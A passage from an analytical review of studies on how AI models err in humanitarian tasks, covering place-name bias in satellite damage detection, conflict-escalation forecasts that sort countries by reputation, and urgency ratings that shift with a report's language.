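Most of the fall in detection came from the 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With a control name, their detection rate dropped from 69.2 to 48.5 per cent. For the 13 proprietary models, which are available only through their developers' services, it dropped from 67.7 to 61.0 per cent. Naming the site of a different disaster also did not increase the proprietary models' false alarms compared with giving no name, perhaps because they detected the mismatch between the name and the picture.

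Individual models varied even more:

| Model | False alarms, no name | True place | True place and date | Control place | Detection, no name | Detection, control place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.2% | 34.3% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.9% | 28.1% | 51.0% | 1.1% | 75.4% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.5% | 8.9% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 5.9% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
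| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 58.3% | 54.7% |

False alarms rose with the true name in 24 of the 27 models. Claude Haiku 5.5 was one of the three exceptions, but it missed about four in ten damaged scenes. Gemini 3.8 Flash found nearly nine in ten whatever the label, with a moderate rise in false alarms. For an agency choosing a model, this table is more useful than the average of all 27. Chen and colleagues set reasoning to low or turned it off wherever they could, so the figures may not apply to models that reason for longer before answering.

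The effect did not depend on the yes-or-no format. When the researchers asked what percentage of buildings a disaster had damaged, naming the place raised the estimates for intact scenes in all 27 models, by an average of 3.0 points. Among the 20 models that could draw boxes around damaged buildings, naming the place raised the share of intact scenes with at least one box by 10.0 points for open-weight models and 1.9 points for proprietary ones.

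### Dates and before-and-after pairs

False alarms rose to 21.6 per cent when the added sentence gave the month of the disaster as well as the place, as in "the port of Beirut, Lebanon (August 2020)". This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the intact images were taken before the disasters and the date was therefore wrong. It is reasonable to predict damage in an image of the port that is labelled with the month of the explosion.

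A second set of 137 images avoids this problem. They were taken after 27 of the disasters but show areas that had escaped damage, so both the place name and the date were accurate. The place name alone still raised the false-alarm rate by 5.6 points. In nine open-weight models studied more closely, the name and date together raised it from 13.6 to 32.8 per cent.

Analysts normally compare an image from after the disaster with one from before. When Chen and colleagues gave models both images, naming the place raised false alarms by 16.9 points, three times as much as with the later image alone, and it did so in every model. The earlier image ought to have helped, since comparing the two shows that nothing has changed. The reason for the increase is unclear, but two images of a famous site taken at different times may suggest that something happened in between.

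The researchers then kept the place the same and shifted the date by up to two years in either direction. The proprietary models had no extra false alarms for dates before the disaster, based on when the models placed it. Their false alarms jumped in the month it struck and faded over the next two years, which would fit a place that was gradually rebuilding. Some open-weight models that were less accurate about when the disaster happened also had spikes exactly twelve months before and after it. They had apparently associated the place with a month of the year, regardless of the year.

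Without any image, models expected damage at the named place and date 80.3 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 23.9 per cent when they were shown an image of intact buildings. When shown a plain grey rectangle, models reported damage 9.2 per cent of the time with the name and date, and 0.8 per cent without them. An expectation can therefore cause a false alarm even when the image contains no building to misread.

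### Where to send one rescue team

Chen and colleagues next asked models to act on the images. In one task, a model had a single search-and-rescue team and two images from the same disaster, one showing an intact site and the other a damaged one. For Beirut, one request might label the intact site as the port of Beirut and the damaged site as the port of Jounieh, another Lebanese port that had no such disaster. A second request swapped the labels.

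Across 21 disasters, models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the famous name. The difference appeared in 26 of the 27 models and was slightly larger for proprietary models (12.0 points) than for open-weight ones (9.4).

In a simpler task, models saw one site and chose between no action, monitoring, an inspection team and a search-and-rescue team. They sent a team to intact sites 7.8 points more often when given the disaster's place name than when given the control name. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because inspecting a building near a known explosion can be a sensible precaution. But when there is only one team, sending it to intact buildings leaves people at the damaged site without help.

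### Does the effect come from what models have read?

If models are recalling past disasters, the effect should be larger for disasters they have learned more about. Chen and colleagues measured this in ten open-weight models, using text alone. They tested how strongly each model linked a description of a disaster to the right place, and whether it assigned a higher probability to the opening of the disaster's Wikipedia article than to a copy with a false place and dates. They also asked five factual questions, such as what caused the disaster and which district it hit hardest.

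The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the rise in false alarms caused by naming the place and date. Beirut had the largest rise. The correlation was weaker for public attention (0.33), the death toll (0.26), and the number of mentions in a large collection of web text (0.24). With only 43 disasters, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.24 would arise by chance about one time in eight.

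As a better test, the researchers took images from four disasters in 2025 and 2026, including floods in Nepal in August 2026, and tested each model only on the disasters it did not recognise. In open-weight models, the false alarm rate was 5.9 per cent without the place and date and 3.6 per cent with them. It rose to 23.7 per cent when the researchers labelled the same images with the names and dates of five famous disasters.

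Proprietary models were a little different, with false alarms rising from 1.4 to 3.5 per cent for disasters they did not recognise and to 7.3 per cent under the famous names. Perhaps a few had learned more about the unrecognised disasters than they could reproduce when asked, or perhaps the mention of a specific place and month made them more likely to report damage. With only 19 pairs of images, the small rise for unrecognised disasters could also be noise.

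Chen and colleagues looked for the source of this knowledge using OLMo-2, a pair of language models whose training text is public. Disasters that appeared more often in that text had higher knowledge scores, with correlations of 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one. But the researchers did not show OLMo-2 any images, so the link between text and knowledge comes from different models than the link between knowledge and false alarms. If mentions affected false alarms only by adding to knowledge, their correlation with false alarms should be roughly 0.57 × 0.55, or 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.24 is consistent with that.

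Two further patterns fit the explanation, though both have alternatives. Across 17 models from three families, the effect was 11.0 points larger in a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned). Bigger models memorize more of their training text. The effect also varied by language. It was 10.6 points when the researchers asked in languages with big Wikipedia editions, such as French and Arabic, and 2.1 points in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. There may be less text about these disasters in those four languages, but the models may also be worse at processing them and so respond less to the added sentence.

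The finding on model size appears to conflict with *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that larger models are often better at letting an image override a misleading expectation. But that paper tested simpler conflicts, such as a caption that suggests volleyball under a picture of women playing football. A larger model may be better at recognising a ball and also have learned far more about Beirut in training. Damage is harder to recognise from above than a ball on a beach, so this prior knowledge can influence the answer more.

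These results are strong evidence that stored knowledge drives the effect, but much weaker evidence that news coverage does. The measure of public attention used Wikipedia page views, number of language editions and article length. The mention counts covered all kinds of web text, not only news.

### How the name enters the answer

The name could cause false alarms by making the model process the image less accurately, or by changing the verdict without affecting how the model processes the image. Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of ten open-weight models to find out which.

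A model splits the image and the text into a sequence of small pieces and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, a piece can take in information from the pieces before it through a mechanism called attention. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell damaged areas from intact ones using a model's internal numbers. These classifiers scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, whether or not the request included the place and date, so adding those details did not remove the information about the buildings.

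They then blocked attention to the name and date in nine models where these had increased false alarms. Blocking it only from the final position, where the model produces its answer, changed very little. Blocking it from the words of the question as well removed the effect, and false alarms fell from 32.8 to 11.3 per cent. So the name affects the answer by changing how the model processes the question. This happens mostly in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last third.

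The name and date made "yes" more likely on 80.5 per cent of the images of intact areas, but changed the answer from no to yes on only 22.0 per cent. Counting false alarms therefore understates how often the name and date affect the model's judgement, which matters if an agency ranks sites by the model's probability of damage.

Fang and colleagues similarly found that some models correctly answered every question about who was playing what in a picture but still completed its caption with the wrong word. Even when models answered all the questions correctly, they were 1.8 to 7.8 points less accurate at completing the caption if the text alone strongly suggested a wrong word. Both studies examined models with public weights, so the mechanism in the leading proprietary models is still unknown.

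### When nobody names the place

Leaving out the place name may not hide the location, because a model can guess where a picture comes from. In *AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World*, Huang, Huang and colleagues found that models could name the right city for up to 53.8 per cent of images, and did substantially better for economically developed places.

Chen and colleagues tested models on 204 satellite images of homes in 34 countries, none with visible damage. In separate requests, they asked the models where each image was from and whether it showed damage. They counted a country as conflict-affected if fighting involving a state had killed at least 1,000 people there in any year from 2014 to 2023. The more often models placed a country's images in conflict-affected countries, the more damage they reported in those images. The correlation was 0.77 for open-weight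 models and 0.54 for proprietary ones.

Open-weight models often guessed that images were from Ukraine, even when they were from Canada or North Korea. When the models placed an image from a peaceful country in a conflict-affected country, they reported damage 19.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent when they placed it in another peaceful country.

These guesses may not have caused the damage reports. Something in the picture, such as bare ground around the houses, could lead a model both to report damage and to guess a war zone. Arid scenery was more strongly associated with damage reports than the guessed country was. Models reported damage in 45.7 per cent of their answers about images of Khartoum, and the rate hardly changed when the researchers gave the images the colours of Rotterdam. The location prompt may also have skewed the guesses towards war zones, because it included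 a question about whether any major disaster or notable event had happened there.

Naming a country in the request is a better test, since the picture stays the same. In open-weight models, naming a peaceful country cut damage reports from 12.8 to 3.3 per cent, while naming a different conflict-affected country raised them only to 15.0. In proprietary models, naming a peaceful country cut them from 7.4 to 4.9 per cent, and naming a conflict-affected one raised them to 8.2. A country's reputation for peace had a larger effect than a reputation for war. Every building was intact, so naming a peaceful country reduced false reports, but it could also lead a model to miss real damage.

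### What each safeguard costs

Chen and colleagues tested the safeguards that developers commonly use on requests that gave both the place and the date. Without any safeguard, including these details raised false alarms by 14.5 points.

| Safeguard | Rise in false alarms that remains (points) | Change in detection (points) | Cases left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use only the image | 3.3 | −21.3 | 0% |
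| Also let it answer "unsure" | 3.8 | −20.0 | 3.4% |
| Have it criticise and revise its answer | 6.3 | −14.6 | 0.3% |
| Have it list visible damage first | 9.5 | −4.8 | 0.5% |
| Discard reports with confidence below 95 | 4.0 | −20.8 | 26.2% |
| Take a majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 | +3.7 | 0% |
| Discard answers that change with the name | 0 | +2.2 | 16.5% |
| Supply a damage detector's estimate | 8.2 | −3.6 | 0% |
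| Supply the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 | +3.8 | 0% |

Telling models to rely on the image made them less likely to report damage of any kind, including real damage. The wording may be partly responsible, because the instruction ended with "if the image itself shows no damaged buildings, answer no". With a more balanced instruction, models might miss less real damage. Asking models to answer carefully did not help.

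Voting across models didn't help, because many of them had the same expectations about the same famous places and so made the same mistakes. Asking one model five times had no effect either, because it tended to repeat its mistake. Confidence scores also did little to separate false alarms from correct reports. False alarms caused by the name and date had a median confidence of 85 out of 100, compared with 90 for correct reports.

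The researchers took the detector's estimates from SKAI, a program built to classify building damage. How much the estimates helped depended on the instructions given with them. When the researchers told models to weigh the image and the estimate together, the rise in false alarms fell to 6.7 points and detection dropped by about one point. When they warned that such tools can be unreliable and told models to use their own judgement, the rise was still 9.8 points. Chen and colleagues rightly stress that no safeguard removed the effect without a drawback, but halving the rise is worth losing one point of detection.

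Some false alarms remained even when the supplied estimate correctly stated that no buildings were damaged. This is surprising given the results of *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026), in which three smaller models judged street-level photographs alongside written records. When a record contradicted the photograph, the models' answers usually moved towards the record. In the satellite test, however, the models' memory of the disaster could also influence their answers, along with the image and the estimate.

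Further training on satellite images gave mixed results, but it was tested only on small, older models. One further-trained model, GeoChat, had a 44.0-point gap in false alarms between disaster sites and control places, six times that of the model it came from. Another, TEOChat, had a smaller gap than its predecessor but detected 30.0 points less real damage.

The most promising option may be to ask the model about each image with and without the place name, and have an analyst check the cases where the answers differ. The analyst would check about one case in six, a modest workload for a team that would otherwise check them all. This would not catch a mistake the model makes both times, such as one based on its own guess about the place.

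### Famous disasters in rich and poor countries

When Chen and colleagues added only the place name, false alarms rose most for southwestern Haiti, by 28.6 points, followed by the port of Beirut, by 25.9. Neither place is in a rich country, and Haiti is among the poorest countries in the Americas. If models have inherited an uneven sense of where disasters happen, it is skewed towards places with memorable disasters, including some poor places.

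A place does not necessarily get better help when a model reports more damage there. If a model marks intact streets in Haiti as damaged, a team can end up there instead of at collapsed houses a few kilometres away. Towns without a famous disaster are more clearly harmed, because a model may overlook their first one. This group would include both poor districts that the press has always ignored and quiet towns in France.

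The choice of disasters limits this comparison. Nineteen of the 43 were in the United States, none was a drought or famine, and all were documented well enough to have an English Wikipedia article. The researchers simulated an obscure place by putting a control name on an image of a known disaster, so they did not test a disaster that the press had neglected.

A name can also have the opposite effect when the question is more subjective. *UrbanFeel* (2025) labeled the same 100 street scenes with the names of six cities. GPT-4o sometimes judged a street less wealthy when the label said Paris or Milan than when it said Cape Town, possibly because an ordinary street fell short of expectations for Paris. A model asked how badly a city is coping might similarly judge the city against its reputation. Such effects are not unique to models. Baiocchetti, Castaldo and colleagues argue in *The Adverse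 Impacts of Disasters In-Name-Only* that the place name people give a disaster can itself do harm if it does not match the area hit.

Chen and colleagues did not change what any model had learned about a disaster, so their evidence that this knowledge causes the effect comes from comparisons between disasters and between models. Researchers could test the claim directly by editing what a model has learned about the Beirut explosion and then giving it images of the port again. The study also left out radar images and systems that look up recent reports. One such system, the prototype in *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026), combines aerial images with retrieved text such as social media posts. It slightly underestimated flooding in outlying areas where posts were scarce.

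The rescue decisions were simulated, with no human analyst to check them. An analyst who opened the image of the port of Beirut would probably see that the buildings were standing and overrule the false alarm. Missed damage is harder to catch, because an analyst with thousands of images to review has little reason to open one the model has marked as intact.

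## Can models tell when a little-covered conflict is getting worse?

An aid agency working in a long war needs to know when the violence is about to get worse. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether two language models could predict this in 22 countries, some of which get far more news coverage than others. For most of the countries, each model gave the same answer every month. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and attributes this to uneven coverage in their training text. The results support her conclusion about categories much better than they support her explanation for it.

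### Articles per event

Nemkova calculated each country's attention ratio, the number of articles per event, from January 2020 to February 2026. Israel's ratio was 63.9, which is 224 times Myanmar's 0.29 before rounding. Ukraine had the most articles, about 1.1 million, but only 4.21 per event because it also had the most events, 266,664.

The events come from ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, whose staff record battles, attacks and protests from news reports, charities' communications and government sources. ACLED therefore misses events that nobody reported, and *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) notes that its coverage can vary with the density of local media and the political visibility of the violence. ACLED also adds some events late. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict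 Event Data*, downloaded the African data every week for almost a year. For one week in June 2024, ACLED listed 445 events at the end of June and 870 by December. Deadlier events appeared sooner, and events in politically restrictive countries appeared later.

The articles come from GDELT, a database that uses software to scan online news and label the events reported. GDELT can create several entries for one event, so Nemkova counted distinct web addresses of English-language articles with conflict labels. This count leaves out reporting in local languages and gives a two-line agency report the same weight as a long investigation.

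Nemkova argues that these gaps make the 224-fold figure conservative. That is probably right for missing events, since adding unrecorded attacks in Myanmar would lower its ratio further. But adding the missing articles could lower the figure, because Burkina Faso gets a lot of coverage in French and Yemen in Arabic, and models train on those languages too.

The figure also depends heavily on Israel. ACLED records a strike on Gaza as an event in Palestine, but some articles about it may count towards Israel, which would inflate Israel's ratio. Without Israel, the largest gap is 53-fold, between Myanmar and Belarus, but Belarus's ratio is high mainly because it has almost no conflict events. The gap between Myanmar and Ukraine, two countries at war, is about 15-fold.

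Counting events also gives a protest the same weight as a massacre. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) lists 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, 17,427 in Israel and Palestine together, and 14,537 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. As with disasters, some of the most heavily covered places were also the deadliest. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the clearest case of neglect by both measures, with the third-highest number of deaths and one of the lowest attention ratios.

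### Predicting whether deaths will rise

Nemkova gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked them to predict whether conflict there would escalate. An escalation meant that deaths exceeded 130 per cent of a baseline calculated from two recent weeks of deaths. This measures change rather than severity, so a rise from 10 deaths to 14 counts, but a steady toll of thousands a month does not.

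The test covered the last 30 months for each country. Of these 660 cases, 132 were escalations. For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns a few numbers into a probability, on the earlier months. The regression received eleven facts about recent violence in each case, such as total deaths and whether the trend was rising, but not the country's name.

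Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which is 1 for a perfect forecaster:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (all alarms + all escalations)

A model that raises 10 alarms, 5 of them correct, when there are 8 escalations scores 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56.

The table groups countries by attention ratio: up to 2 articles per event, 2 to 10, and more than 10.

| | Little-covered | Middle | Most-covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
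| Escalations | 53 of 210 | 74 of 330 | 5 of 120 | 132 of 660 |
| Always answer yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 little-covered cases, so its score there is what anyone would get by always predicting escalation. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the 120 most-covered cases, so it missed all five that occurred. When Nemkova added the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months, both models' overall scores fell.

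*Invisible Conflicts*, an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, gives somewhat different figures for the same study, showing a similar but less extreme pattern. In this version, the models caught 91.8 per cent of escalations in little-covered countries and 23.1 per cent in the most-covered ones.

### Telling bad months from bad places

F1 is a poor measure of whether a model can tell when a country's conflict will get worse. Deaths rose in a third of the test months in Burkina Faso and never in Poland, so a model can score fairly well by recognising violent countries. Answering yes every month for the 12 countries with the most escalations, and no every month for the other ten, would have scored 0.42, more than the regression, though choosing those 12 countries takes hindsight.

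It is more informative to compare how often a model raised an alarm before an escalation with how often it did so in other months. Nemkova's results imply these figures:

| | Alarms in escalation months | Alarms in other months |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 59% | 34% |
| Llama, name only | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, name only | 52% | 39% |
| Llama, with event counts | 32% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 18% | 25% |

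When both models are given only the country's name, their apparent skill comes from differences between countries. Llama caught 110 of the 132 escalations. It would have caught 109 on average if it had raised the same number of alarms in each country but in randomly chosen months. GPT-4o caught 68, compared with about 70 if its alarms had been randomly timed in the same way. Neither model showed any sign of being able to tell when a particular country's conflict would get worse, which strongly supports Nemkova's claim that they were categorising countries.

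Better results would have been surprising, because Llama 3.3's training data ended in December 2023, before 26 of its 30 test months. A human expert who had read nothing since 2023 could do little more than guess from South Sudan's history whether deaths there would rise in May 2025.

The regression, by contrast, had up-to-date figures, including the baseline that deaths had to exceed. Its higher score shows that recent violence helps predict escalation, but not that the regression would beat a language model given the same information.

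### What happened when the models had more information

Even with the event counts, the language models were at a disadvantage to the regression. The counts covered the three months before the 30-day window that the regression used, and they were counts of events, although the question was about deaths. The regression had also learned from 968 earlier cases how such numbers relate to escalation, while the language models had no examples.

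Even so, the counts helped in some ways. In the little-covered countries, Llama had raised an alarm every month. With the counts it raised alarms in only a third of months, and the share that were correct rose from 25 to 30 per cent. Its F1 fell because it missed 32 of the 53 escalations. In Myanmar, the least-covered country, GPT-4o had also predicted an escalation every month. With the counts it raised only five alarms and still caught all three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, neither model caught any of the seven escalations with the counts. There are too few cases in each country to explain the difference.

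GPT-4o's overall result is harder to excuse. When given the counts, it was less likely to raise an alarm before an escalation than in other months, so picking months at random would have worked better.

A later study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), gave the same two models much more information: 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the predictions of two conventional machine-learning models. It asked whether deaths would rise by more than 30 per cent over the next two weeks in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. They rose by that much in 65 of 310 cases.

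When Llama answered directly, its F1 was 0.278, below the 0.35 it would have got by always answering yes. About 22 per cent of the escalations it predicted were real, barely above the 21 per cent of all cases that were escalations. In Myanmar, it had predicted an escalation every month when given only the name, but now it missed every escalation. The bias towards alarm therefore depends on how the question is asked, and more information can make the model miss escalations instead.

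Nemkova and Indukuri got a better result by having Llama identify what made a case uncertain, such as conflicting sources or old data, and then follow a fixed instruction for that problem. Llama's F1 rose to 0.379, and to 0.353 in Myanmar. The improvement is uncertain because it was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. It still weakens Nemkova's earlier claim that nothing done at the time of the forecast can fix the failure. Nemkova based that claim on the results of adding three event counts to a prompt.

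### Coverage, or a label for countries at war?

Low coverage doesn't seem to explain Llama's constant predictions of escalation, because it also predicted escalation every month for Ukraine, Sudan, Palestine, Haiti, Mali and Israel, and Israel has the highest attention ratio of all. It never predicted escalation for Colombia, Lebanon, Mexico, Belarus or Poland. A simpler explanation is that Llama associates some countries with war and answers yes whenever it is asked about violence there. Models that assessed satellite images similarly reported more damage in images they attributed to conflict-affected countries.

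Such a label could come from the news if nearly every article about a country is about its war, however many articles there are. The attention ratio wouldn't show this, because it measures only the amount of coverage.

The evidence from the most-covered countries is weaker still. Belarus and Poland had no escalations in the test months, so the correct answer for them was always no. Four of the group's five escalations were in Iran and the fifth was in Israel. A model that raised alarms at random in one month out of five would miss all five escalations about a third of the time, so we can infer very little from GPT-4o's score of zero about how it treats well-covered countries in general.

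GPT-4o's most serious misses were in the middle group, where it never predicted an escalation in Ethiopia, Lebanon or Colombia. Ethiopia had 11 escalations, more than any country except Haiti, while Lebanon had eight and Colombia had six. Among the little-covered countries, GPT-4o raised an alarm every month for Burkina Faso but in only 9 of 30 months for Somalia, where it caught one of seven escalations. The two models thus treated the same little-covered countries differently, though their training data presumably included similar news.

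Nemkova rules out one alternative explanation, that little-covered conflicts are harder to predict because ACLED has poor data on them. The regression used the same data and scored almost the same for little-covered countries as for the middle group. But Nemkova acknowledges that without access to the models' training data, the study can't establish that coverage caused their answers.

### Have newer models improved?

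Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and forecasting systems have improved a lot since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now roughly match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. These systems typically search for recent information and combine several forecasts. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

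Some ForecastBench questions use ACLED conflict data. One type, described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), asks whether a country will have more events of some kind in a 30-day period than its monthly average over the past year, which is close to what an aid agency would want to know. The other type asks whether there will be more than ten times that average, which rarely happens. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro on a sample that included 40 ACLED questions, only five of which had the answer yes. Every method did well on them, but so would someone who always answered no. A good overall score on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that a system can tell when a war is getting worse.

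Language models may still improve a statistical forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined the two on 72 ACLED questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, using four older models, including Llama-3.3-70B. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Adding the language models lowered the score from 0.155 to 0.149. With so few questions, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

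More recent models don't always benefit from reading the news either. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. Searching the web, including news, improved every model's overall score, and the best models matched the prices on a prediction market. But on geopolitical questions, searching helped little on average and made some models worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because much of the published material on those events was commentary and rival predictions. The earlier *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) also found that news reduced accuracy on some topics, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest reports.

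There is better evidence that recent models can follow a war as it develops. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the war that followed the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. The models saw only the news available at each of 11 moments and were asked what would happen next. They at first expected the fighting to be contained quickly, then shifted towards predicting a longer conflict as reports came in. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many parties. A model that only had a fixed label for Iran would not have changed its forecast this way. But this was among the most heavily reported wars in the world, and the models had a fresh summary of events at every step.

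None of these tests compares heavily covered conflicts with neglected ones, so it is unclear whether the 2026 models still give constant answers about places like the Central African Republic. A good test would give a model the same recent figures used in the regression, with and without the country's name, and check whether it identifies the worse months within each country.

### What constant alarm means for responders

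Llama predicted an escalation in Burkina Faso in all 30 months, and ten of those predictions were right. A model that had absorbed the news media's neglect of the country might be expected to predict calm instead, as GPT-4o did for Ethiopia. An agency that used Llama's forecasts to decide whether Burkina Faso needed attention at all would not have overlooked it.

But if the agency could afford extra medical staff for only ten of the 30 months, Llama's forecasts wouldn't help it choose which ten, and ten months chosen at random would include only three or four of the escalations.

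Agencies that face this choice can use systems built for it. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a tool that predicts the number of violent events in every country and province over the next six four-week periods and updates its predictions every week. VIEWS produces monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. But in a country where reports arrive late, a forecast based on last week's count may start from half the true number of attacks.

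## Does the language of a report change how urgent a model thinks it is?

Reports from a neglected war may be in a language the model reads badly, because people in little-covered places often write in languages with little training text. Nemkova notes that GDELT, the news database behind the attention ratios, contains hardly any local reporting in Bambara, Hausa, Tigrinya or Burmese, and that training text also leans towards English. If one flood victim asks for help in Tigrinya and another in English, a system might put the English message first even though both describe the same danger.

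The system might lose some of the message's meaning when translating it into English, or misinterpret the original. Neither problem has much to do with the news. News coverage matters more when someone asks about a wider event, such as how many people an airstrike killed, because the model might interpret the question correctly but draw on a different account from its training data in each language.

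### One gas leak, six languages

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) had ChatGPT write short disaster scenarios, selected 100, and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of Meta's translation model NLLB-200. A language model then rated each scenario on a six-step scale from Not Urgent to Critical, following instructions in the same language as the scenario.

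One scenario describes a major gas leak in a residential area that needs evacuation and repair teams at once. The model rated it Critical in English, Low in Marathi and Not Urgent in Amharic. The table shows the four scenarios whose ratings varied most, and a score from 0 to 100 for how well the same model translated each language into English. Ticona and Anastasopoulos take a score below 20 to mean that the translation loses much of the information.

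| | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Tornado in a city centre | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising fast | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
| Wind, minor damage | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No label |
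| Translation into English | – | 42.0 | 34.9 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 1.4 |

The rater was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model that officially supports only eight languages. It could barely translate Amharic, so its Amharic ratings are probably little more than guesses. It gave a usable label for at least 80 per cent of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages, including English.

The model was also a poor judge in English, where it rated a request to trim trees before a storm as more urgent than opening shelters beside rising rivers. In Spanish, which it does support, it rated the minor wind damage Critical and the tornado Low. Much of the variation may therefore come from the model's unreliability rather than from the language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos don't report testing how much its ratings change when an English sentence is reworded. The model also didn't always rate the English version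 as more urgent, since it rated the rising rivers Critical in Marathi and only Medium in English. The study is a good reason not to let a tiny model sort messages in languages it doesn't support, but it provides little evidence about larger models.

### Did people agree any better?

Ticona and Anastasopoulos also recruited two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, all graduate students working in the United States. Each rated half the scenarios in English and the other half in their native language. The paper concludes that people judged urgency consistently across languages while the model did not.

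The paper's own figures don't support the first half of that claim. Two grids, one for people and one for the model, show how often scenarios with each urgency label in English received a different label in translation. The grids are probably swapped, because the human result quoted in the text appears in the model's grid and the model result appears in the human grid. If so, none of the seven scenarios that people rated Critical in English kept that label in translation, and two became Not Urgent.

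The percentages in that grid imply that the English and translated labels matched for 17 of the 100 scenarios. About 22 would match by chance, given how often each label was used. If the grids are the right way round after all, the human labels matched for 37 scenarios, against about 34 by chance, so the labels don't agree closely either way.

The other evidence is that speakers of different languages used each label about equally often overall, but they could have done that while disagreeing about every scenario. Each scenario also had only one rating per language, and a different person rated it in English, so the comparison mixes differences between languages with differences between people. These weaknesses in the human ratings don't justify the model's ratings, because a serious gas leak is urgent when reported in Amharic, regardless of how the eight students rated it.

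### What gets lost in translation

Some of the translations were faulty. The Chinese version of the gas leak reads more like a leak of atmosphere, and the Marathi version of the wind scenario seems to drop the request for help. But the Marathi version of the gas leak keeps both the danger and the need for urgent action, so a translation error can't explain why the model rated that version Low.

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested better systems than the small NLLB-200 on sentences about Covid-19: Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A system counted as usable for a language if it passed minimum scores on two measures of overlap with a human translation.

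About half of the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities had a usable system for translating into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translating out of English. An agency is therefore more likely to understand a message than to be able to answer it. Dinka, a major language of South Sudan, had no system that was even borderline usable in either direction, and the best results for Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde also fell short of usable.

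Translation quality can also fall without warning. On one of the two measures, Google's score for translating Somali into English dropped from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026. An agency that tested the system in 2023 and relied on it in 2025 would have received much worse translations than in its test.

These scores measure overlap in wording, not urgency, so a translation could pass both thresholds and still lose the word "immediately". The test sentences also came mostly from edited sources such as Wikipedia and medical papers, which are easier to translate than a hurried text message.

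### Real messages from mothers in India

In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had models label 3,153 real WhatsApp messages as emergencies, not emergencies, or too vague to tell. The messages were sent to an Indian charity for mothers and newborns, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Many people type Nepali and the Indian languages in the Roman alphabet, with no fixed spelling, and more than four in five of the Hindi messages were written this way.

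Roman script lowered the models' overall scores, by as much as 24 points for some combinations of model and language. But it made little difference to how often they recognised an emergency. These are the averages for four of the best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o:

| Label given to real emergencies | English | Native script | Roman script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
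| Not an emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Too vague to tell | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |

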